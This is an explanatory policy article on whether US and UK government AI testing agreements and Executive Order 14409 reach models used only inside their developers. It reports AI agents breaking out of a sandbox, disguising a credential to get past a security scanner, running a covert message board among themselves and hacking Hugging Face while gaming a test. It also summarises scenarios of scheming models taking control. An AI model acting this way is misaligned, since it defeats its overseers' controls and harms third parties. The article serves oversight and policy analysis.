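# Whether government pre-deployment testing agreements can reach AI models used only inside their developers

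## The testing agreements and the models that stay inside a company

Under a pre-deployment testing agreement, a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily lets a government body examine its models before the public can use them. The US government announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers of leading models also voluntarily show them early to a UK government testing body. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability.

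The agreements developed around public release. But a developer's own staff usually use a model well before any public release, sometimes for months, and the developer may decide never to release it. The word "deployment" tends to blur distinctions that determine whether official testers can examine such models under the present agreements and, if they can't, what would have to change.

### The stages of a model's life

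A developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. The whole process takes weeks or months, and the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers can run and measure each checkpoint, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the model that customers eventually get.

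At some point a few of the staff start to use one of these versions in their jobs, perhaps to write and correct code. This is the start of internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, as distinct from training or evaluation. Running a checkpoint through a set of exam questions is evaluation, while having it fix a bug in the company's own software is internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines the term a little differently. It counts a system as internally deployed when the company makes it available "exclusively for the developing organization". By that definition, a model counts even if nobody has used it yet, and stops counting once outsiders have it too. The primer also observes that developers may find out what a model can do by letting staff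 use it ("dogfooding"), so in practice evaluation and use overlap.

Later, most of the staff may have the model, and engineers may have connected it to the company's code, its databases and the computing clusters on which it trains its next models. Stix and colleagues cite Google, which by 2024 was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, as an early sign of where this leads. Outsiders know little about this stage. The primer describes the permissions an internal model might hold, but its authors acknowledge that they had no public evidence and inferred these permissions from what the work would require. The model in use may also differ from the one the public will get. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and do not offer these versions to the public.

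The developer may then give the model to trusted partners, selected outside organisations that receive it before the public does or instead of the public. The standard example is a company that runs critical infrastructure and wants to find security flaws in its software before an attacker does. Public release comes last, when anybody can use the model through an app or a programming interface, or in some cases download the weights.

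Models do not always go through these stages in order. A developer can start using a checkpoint while training continues, skip the trusted-partner stage, or stop at any stage.

### Where government testing comes in the sequence

In most of the agreements, "deployment" has meant public release and not internal use, so pre-deployment testing is evaluation before public release. But Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly include internal use. In practice, however, testing has followed the narrower meaning and has usually happened late, when the developer has a nearly finished model and plans to launch it.

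Government testing shortly before release can come months after a developer's staff start using a model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to the same primer. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. If official testers had received GPT-4 30 days before its release, OpenAI's staff would already have had it for about five months. This is a rough estimate based on one old case. Developers also don't have to wait until the last month. A test on a checkpoint halfway through training is also "before public release", so the government could get access much earlier if both sides want it.

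### Unreleased and internal-only

An unreleased model is any model that the public cannot get. That includes a model that trusted partners already have, and it includes a checkpoint that nobody uses for anything but measurement. An internal-only model is narrower: it is in internal deployment, and no outside user has it, whether or not the developer plans a release. So every internal-only model is unreleased, but plenty of unreleased models are not internal-only. (Staff also go on using a model after its launch. Such a model is still in internal deployment, but it is no longer internal-only.)

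In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements, the US testing centre reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased". This is good evidence that official testers see models the public does not have. It is not yet evidence that they have seen an internal-only model, because a model shared with twenty partner firms could also be described as unreleased.

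Internal-only models also differ in whether their developer plans to release them. If a release is planned, an agreement that ties testing to release should eventually lead to a test, and the only objection can be that it comes after months of internal use. If no release is planned, such an agreement never requires a test. GPT-4 was awaiting release in late 2022. A modest example with no planned release is TestGen-LLM, a tool for writing software tests that Meta, according to Stix and colleagues, deployed only internally, for its Instagram and Facebook platforms. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release is planned, or even that a model exists. An Anthropic employee later told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

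Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of models to stay inside their developers for good. Their main reason is that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could be worth more to its developer as labour than as a product. They add that releasing a model lets competitors use the developer's best system, which a company in a close race may prefer to avoid. They also cite Safe Superintelligence, a company whose one declared product is a safe superintelligence, and infer that everything it builds before then will very likely remain in-house.

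Frontier developers have an obvious incentive to release their models, since they earn their revenue by selling access to them. Most of the primer's actual cases are models that were released late. A frontier model that stays internal permanently is therefore more of a forecast than a documented fact. Still, a developer doesn't need to announce such a model, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

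### The two institutes

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and brief in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre's job is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

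Nothing in that brief lets CAISI demand a model, and Congress had not given it that power by the summer of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing, treats federal testing requirements as something lawmakers might consider and warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The federal government does have means other than voluntary review. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

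The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which does not change the scope of existing law, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its announced testing agreements with frontier developers all predate the change and are associated with the name CAISI. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP anonymously that its staff had been asked to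 report informally to a White House office.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading systems before and after launch. Its research covers cyber misuse, the strength of models' safeguards, whether models behave as their developers intend, how people can keep control of them if they don't, and how well models can conduct AI research. The ability to conduct AI research matters a good deal for internal use, because frontier developers have more of that work than any other.

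UK AISI also has no power to compel developers, so its early access to models depends on their consent. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions, and would exchange information with companies voluntarily. Its renaming as the AI Security Institute did not change this. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the new name, said the institute's work "won't change", as quoted in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, and the institute still describes itself as a research organisation.

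### What a testing agreement has to settle

Testing agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together. Unlike a contract, a memorandum normally creates no obligation that a court would enforce, and either party can withdraw. The 2024 agreements were of this type. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum sets up a framework for access to its "major new models" before and after their public release.

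However loose the drafting, a testing agreement has four parts: a trigger, access, tests and a consequence.

The trigger is the event that starts a duty, or an invitation, to give access or information. The familiar trigger is a planned public release. Executive Order 14409 adds a capability test, because its early-access scheme is for "covered frontier models", whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified benchmarking. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the voluntary framework. It disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

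Access covers what the testers receive, for how long and under what conditions. They might get only an ordinary customer account. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense because a model may be able to answer questions about malware even if its safeguards make it refuse them all.

The evaluators then choose which tests to run. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure may make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered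 it in most cases. Such results reflect both what a model knows and whether its safeguards hold, and the safeguard results may differ for a version that only staff use.

The consequence is what the developer or the government does with a test result. In 2024 the US institute planned to send OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, and the British institute leaves release decisions to others. A developer that gets a worrying result can add safeguards or delay the launch. An internal-only model may have no launch to delay, so the agreement would need another consequence in place of delay.

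The main dates so far are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches its AI Safety Institute |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces the first US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the renegotiation of its earlier ones |
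| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for early government access |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises that framework without publishing it |
| By late October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

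## What testing before release fails to catch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that powerful AI models don't fit the usual pattern of product safety testing. Manufacturers test cars, toys and medical devices before selling them, which makes sense because the people at risk are mostly the customers. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and it includes its own earlier work in the testing it criticises.

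### Harm without customers

METR accepts that if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption, release is the right moment to test. But it argues that a developer can put the public at risk merely by having a powerful model, or by using it in-house.

Someone could steal a model's weights whether or not the developer planned to release it. METR adds that training a model is harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks from use by withdrawing the model from its customers or staff, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company's security is weak.

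Employees could also secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. A test that comes after months of internal use is too late to prevent misuse during those months. Stix and colleagues give a mild example from xAI. At one point, the system prompt of its Grok 3 model (the standing instructions that precede every request) included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Outsiders noticed because Grok 3 was a public product, but only other insiders could notice such a change to an internal model.

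Finally, the model could do harm that nobody asked for. METR has in mind AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could also happen during training, before any employee has used the model for work.

Earlier testing would not help equally against theft, misuse by staff and unintended behaviour. Testing cannot prevent theft, but a developer can use it to judge how dangerous stolen weights would be, and so how well to guard them. Limits on access and records of use probably protect against misuse by staff better than any test. The timing of a test matters most for unintended behaviour, because a test might bring out the behaviour itself while there is still time to correct it.

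METR cited no incidents of these kinds. It reasoned from what powerful models might do and from the rules for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone uses the technology. It didn't want developers to drop release testing, which it called "likely a necessary measure" in its footnotes because it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by outside users or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It wanted more effort on neglected measures such as security, monitoring, disclosure of the dangers of non-public models, and earlier testing, at the latest before wide internal use. An extended testing agreement would therefore add to release testing rather than replace it.

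### From an AI researcher to a loss of control

Apollo Research's April 2025 primer develops METR's worry about unintended behaviour into a step-by-step scenario. A model comes out of training misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended. It conceals this by behaving well when it is likely to be observed. Researchers call the covert pursuit of misaligned goals "scheming". The developer, unaware, puts the model to work on AI research. The model does the work well, perhaps cutting the cost of training by two-thirds, so the developer gives it more computing power and wider permissions. The model uses these to entrench itself, for instance by hiding copies of itself, altering the monitoring systems or shaping the training of its successors. By the time people find out, they may be unable to regain control.

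The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Researchers have shown that badly designed training environments can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. They have also observed scheming in frontier models in controlled settings, though Stix and colleagues call these examples "incompetent". Experiments found that models could handle longer and more complex AI research tasks, some of them faster than human researchers, but the authors said that nobody could yet automate the whole process.

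From the point where the model starts to gather power, the story is explicitly hypothetical. Its theoretical support is the "instrumental convergence" hypothesis, which holds that agents with very different goals might all come to seek resources and resist being switched off, because having more resources and avoiding interruptions usually helps with any goal. This reasoning is plausible for capable agents with long-range goals, but in early 2025 there was little evidence about whether training produces such agents.

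Stix and colleagues also worry about speed. They start from a published estimate, based on data, that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient each year. To give a feel for the scale, they then assume that a company using an internal model for its research raises that yearly factor to nine. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it would be more natural to call it a doubling of research speed. Nine is three times three, so the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. If this happened, the company would have less time to examine each new model before the next one replaced it, and people outside would see none of the progress.

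In the primer's other scenario, the model follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people giving them. A company's internal models improve very quickly, and the company, or a few of its leaders, ends up with abilities in hacking, persuasion and intelligence analysis that rival those of a state. The primer describes an executive and a handful of trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the next model and begin to use it for their own ends. Unlike a conventional coup, theirs might not need the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or talk.

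There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the paper doesn't claim any. Its most useful point is that outsiders have been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres, and a burst of progress from software alone would leave no such trace. Early government testing would help by letting officials know that the model exists and roughly what it can do. They would learn much less about what the executive is doing with it.

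### What happened in 2026

METR and Apollo both wrote about what might happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published detailed accounts of actual incidents at the company, and in two of them the main model involved was not available to the public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, found that it behaved in ways the company's evaluations had not revealed, and withdrew it.

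In one of the failures, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had stopped at this barrier, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its work on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential in the model's code. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. It openly told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

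OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on these failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task instead of approving one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

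OpenAI describes this as an internal-only model. A government tester could possibly have found the problem first, but not with the usual kind of test. OpenAI's evaluations failed because they suited models that work for shorter periods, and an outside tester using similarly short tasks would presumably have missed the same things. However, the escape to GitHub happened during an evaluation, so an evaluation can bring out this behaviour if it gives the model hours to work, a hard goal and a barrier worth getting around. OpenAI concludes that companies should start with limited, monitored use and learn from it. That is reasonable, but it also lets a developer put a model to work before outsiders have examined it.

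The more serious case is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes the attack mainly to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI was training in May and June and never intended to release.

The trouble began in training, where agents running the model were supposed to work separately and, in many tasks, without internet access. But they could all reach an internal service that stored software packages. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and they began using the store as a message board. By 26 May an agent had got the store to send requests to the internet on its behalf, and by 26 June agents had administrator rights over the store. On 4 July they overloaded it with traffic and it broke down. OpenAI's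 security team rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages, and the company continued its evaluations.

The evaluation that led to the attack, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may have no solution. Agents that got stuck on them set up a new message board and looked for answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and by 12 July had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents spent much of their effort satisfying a grading rule that they had read about online but that wasn't used in OpenAI's version of the test. An OpenAI alert finally led to an investigation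 on 19 July.

Government testers would never have received Internal Model 1 under an agreement tied to release, and might not have received it under one tied to internal deployment. OpenAI calls the model "internal-only", but the incidents it describes happened in training and evaluation, before or apart from any real work for the company.

If testers had received a checkpoint in June anyway, there would have been misbehaviour to find. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe the computing environment and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent over the course of a training run. A tester who gave the model very hard hacking tasks and plenty of time would quite likely have seen it cheat. But a tester who ran one agent at a time on separate computers would not have seen the message board, which depended on many agents sharing one piece of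 OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also measured a drop of more than a hundredfold in the model's tendency to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and controls that surround ChatGPT. A tester who received the customer version could therefore have been reassured about a model that staff were running without those protections.

Perhaps the simplest way to catch the problem in time was to use what OpenAI already knew. An internal team had noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July breakdown didn't understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment failed as much as security did. Outsiders have not fully checked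 OpenAI's account of May and June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July.

Neither incident comes close to the Apollo scenario. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account gives no sign of a long-term plan to gain power over the company. Some agents refused to take part. But several steps that were hypothetical in 2025 now have real counterparts, including agents that gained administrator rights inside the developer's own network and kept going for weeks without anyone stopping them.

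The scenario also depends on how much AI research the models themselves do. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of the share of its research and development that its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by May.

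Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They also measure who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its research to a model and spend most of the time saved checking the results. We therefore can't infer from the 26% share whether research at Anthropic has doubled in speed, as in the Apollo example, or hardly sped up.

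These figures show that internal use is now very large. They are about Claude, which anyone can buy, so they are not evidence of an internal-only model, and they reveal no fault that an earlier test could have found. A government test of how well a model does AI research would independently check whether it could plausibly be leading as much of the work as its developer reports.

### Objections to testing earlier

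Limiting a model to a company's staff mostly does reduce the risk of misuse, because employees are fewer than customers and their employer knows who they are. But the number of people using a model is a poor guide to the other risks. A thief needs only one copy, and no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. People are also no longer the main users. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checks every action they take. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. Anthropic's systems also flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person.

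Another reply is that testers only have to wait, because most internal models come out soon anyway. How much this matters depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, much longer than the 60 days between the first note in OpenAI's package store and the break-in at Hugging Face. Waiting also doesn't help with a model like Internal Model 1, or with finished models that developers decide to hold back.

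The objection about checkpoints is harder to answer, because models change quickly during training and a result from one week may be wrong the next. OpenAI changed its long-horizon model's behaviour within weeks, so a government report on the earlier version would soon have been out of date. Testing also costs money, and the American centre has little. Still, some problems grow during training, as unauthorised communication did in the run that led to Internal Model 1, and a tester who saw two checkpoints a month apart might have noticed the increase. Early tests are therefore useful as a warning that a problem exists and is getting worse, though it would be a mistake to treat them as a certificate for the finished model.

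Developers can also choose to make time for testing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation, partly so that its researchers can study the model first. Government testers could test the model during the same two weeks.

The developer's own tests may be good enough. Developers know their models best, have the most computing power, and can start testing on the first day. OpenAI caught the long-horizon model's failures and withdrew it without outside help, and a government team might not have done better.

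Developers also judge their own results. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. The evidence for the model's safety was therefore weaker than Anthropic had presented it as being, though this doesn't show that the model was dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the risk report applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

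Developers have changed their positions on this point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, admits that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of November, he was calling for broader rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his proposed risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Anthropic has begun to make such internal assessments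 voluntarily. However, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding about internal deployment.

The Hugging Face case is the best argument against relying on the developer alone. OpenAI's problem was less a lack of tests than the lack of someone who knew about the warning signs, understood them and could stop the work. Some employees had seen those signs in May. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and already used it on most of its staff's coding agents, but had not switched it on for the evaluations in question. OpenAI estimates that the version it runs now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A government tester might have helped spot the problem, provided that OpenAI had shown them the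 May records as well as the model.

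## What the US and UK agreements say about unreleased models

OpenAI had a testing agreement with the US government throughout the weeks when its agents were leaving each other notes in a package store. Whether officials could have used that agreement to ask for Internal Model 1 depends largely on a sentence that NIST published in August 2024 and on terms that have since replaced it.

### The 2024 memoranda

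When NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it described a framework for access to each company's "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". It didn't define "major" or "new". A company could reasonably think of its major models as the ones it names and sells, and leave out a research model it trained for its own use, however capable.

The phrase "prior to" doesn't limit how long before launch a developer can share a model, so handing over a checkpoint nine months before launch would still fit the wording. The agreement therefore covers a model that staff are using while the company prepares to launch it, but it doesn't specify how early testers get access.

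A model that nobody plans to release is harder to fit into this wording. It would be a strained reading to call it permanently "prior to" release because it has never had one. If a surveyor agrees to inspect a landlord's flats before and after each tenancy, we wouldn't normally think that includes the flat where the landlord lives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood the agreement in the ordinary way too. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that he welcomed it as "pre-release testing of our future models".

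NIST also expected the institute and the companies to do joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and it did not mention release when describing this research. A company that wanted officials to study an internal-only model could therefore accurately call that work research. But no particular event triggers the research, so it happens only if both sides want it.

All of this relies on NIST's summary, since the memoranda themselves do not appear to be public. The full texts could contain definitions, notice periods or exclusions that change the answer. But NIST would probably have mentioned a right to inspect models that the companies kept to themselves, because it would have been the most striking term in the agreements.

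Although either party can walk away, the wording matters because it sets what counts as ordinary cooperation. If the terms cover a model, a tester who asks for it is asking the company to do what it said it would do. Otherwise, the tester is asking for a favour, and the company's lawyers have an easy reason to refuse.

### From safety institute to CAISI

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he also directed it to assess foreign AI systems and to represent American interests against what he regarded as burdensome regulation abroad. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, also assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but added no power to demand models.

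The relationships set up by the 2024 agreements evidently continued after the change of name. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had recently helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. Both companies then published accounts of what they had fixed.

It may have changed which dangers the centre looks for, because Lutnick wanted evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks". In June 2025 the risk of internal models misbehaving was mostly theoretical, and a sceptical official could have said that nobody had demonstrated it. A break-in at Hugging Face is much easier to demonstrate. An internal-only model with strong hacking skills now fits that focus well, while one whose only remarkable skill is AI research still fits it less well.

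The word "commercial" could also cause some difficulty. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research "related to commercial AI systems". A model that no customer can buy is arguably not a commercial system, even if a company built it and uses it to make money. One word in a mission statement shouldn't be given much weight, and CAISI has evaluated unreleased models anyway. But an official asking for a model with no planned release would have a stronger case if CAISI's remit explicitly included systems that companies use as well as systems that they sell.

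### The agreements of May 2026

NIST says its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI enable government evaluation of AI models "before they are publicly available", along with assessment after deployment and "other research". This description omits the word "major", which appeared in the 2024 description, so on its face it covers more models.

NIST calls these tests "pre-deployment evaluations", and the phrase about public availability shows that it means evaluations before release. The term alone could also mean evaluations before the developer's own staff start using the model.

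That phrase fits a model with no release date slightly better than the 2024 phrase does, because such a model is not publicly available when testers examine it. But "before" still suggests that the public will eventually get the model, so a milder form of the earlier difficulty remains.

The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed. NIST reported that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not list the changes, so the sentence from 2024 may no longer describe what the two companies have agreed to. This affects the question about Internal Model 1, because OpenAI trained it in May and June 2026, after the renegotiation, and less is known about the new terms than about the old ones.

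Some details of the agreements would make them easier to extend to internal-only models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. NIST also wrote that CAISI had drafted them with enough "flexibility" to respond rapidly to advances in AI. This could mean that CAISI and a developer can add a new kind of model without renegotiating, or it could equally mean that CAISI can update its test questions. The announcement leaves this unclear, but a developer could in any case choose to offer an internal-only model under a voluntary agreement.

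Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement names Meta or Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence's declared plan gives it the most obvious reason of any company to keep its models in-house.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up another route to government testing. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gave a group of officials 60 days to design it. The Treasury Secretary leads the work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and they consult NIST's director, among others. The order does not mention CAISI or its agreements, so it leaves open whether a company that has signed with CAISI would go through both processes or only one.

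The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the cyber threshold for a covered frontier model. The threshold does not depend on release, so a model can pass it while still in training or while only its developer's staff are using it. However, the threshold considers only cyber abilities, so a model that could do most of a company's AI research but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

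The officials also have to design a voluntary framework. One clause would let developers work with the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" are covered. The clause applies to internal-only models because a developer doesn't need a launch date to ask, and can do so on the first day of internal use or earlier.

The designation clause still has limits. A developer that permanently uses a finished model in-house might argue that the model is no longer under development. One could reply that companies keep adjusting their models and that almost anything in a research laboratory is in some sense under development, but the order contains no definition that would settle this. It is also unclear how much the government would see. A developer without cleared staff presumably couldn't run the classified benchmark alone, so officials would probably need some access to the model,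 but the clause entitles them only to "engage" with a developer that has chosen to come forward.

The next clause would let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to receive the model. Release to trusted partners comes before public release, but some reports of the order blur the two. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, gives the period as up to 30 days "before release".

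Suppose a developer's staff begin using a covered model on 1 March, twenty banks receive it on 1 July, and the public gets it on 1 October. Under the access clause, the government could have the model from 1 June, three months after the staff and four months before the public. The government could still have it from 1 June if the developer gave it to the banks but never to the public, so the clause reaches some models that an agreement based on public release would miss.

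Now suppose the developer cancels the plan to share the model with the banks and keeps it for its own research. The access clause never applies, because there is no longer a planned release from which to count back 30 days. The developer could still use the designation clause and learn that it had a covered frontier model, but it would have nothing further to do, because under the order designation does not itself lead to access.

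Internal Model 1 would have fallen into this gap. Its agents' actions in July suggest that it might well have passed a cyber threshold, and OpenAI could have asked for a determination if the framework had existed during the model's training. But the access clause would not have applied, because no release was planned.

An earlier draft of the order, from May, reportedly allowed 90 days before release rather than 30. For a model used internally for six months before launch, as GPT-4 was, testers could have started about halfway through that period instead of in the last month. This would have been a real improvement for models that were going to be released, but it still would not have covered models kept for internal use, because they have no release date to count back from.

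The order's purpose helps explain this design. Much of the rest of the document concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Officials are to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Under another clause of the framework, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. On this view, the danger begins when a model that can find security flaws starts to spread, and the government wants a head start on fixing those flaws. Attackers can't use a model that stays inside one company unless they steal it. This reasoning leaves out cases like the Hugging Face attack, five weeks after Trump signed the order, in which the model itself carried out the attack from inside its developer.

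### The unpublished framework

The order only instructs officials to design a framework, so they might have written something broader, for example by inviting developers to share any covered model once it qualifies. The order would not have prevented a voluntary invitation, since section 3 only bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. We would need to see the framework to know whether it is broader.

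The White House planned to discuss the finished document with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use them.

A lawsuit has produced slightly more information. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the records under freedom of information law and sued to get them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus is a persistent critic of the AI industry and of the administration's approach, but Protect Democracy has posted the redacted pages for anyone to check. He could learn little from them except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan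 Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The case was continuing in mid-September, and the group's lawyer expected to agree on a schedule for further documents soon.

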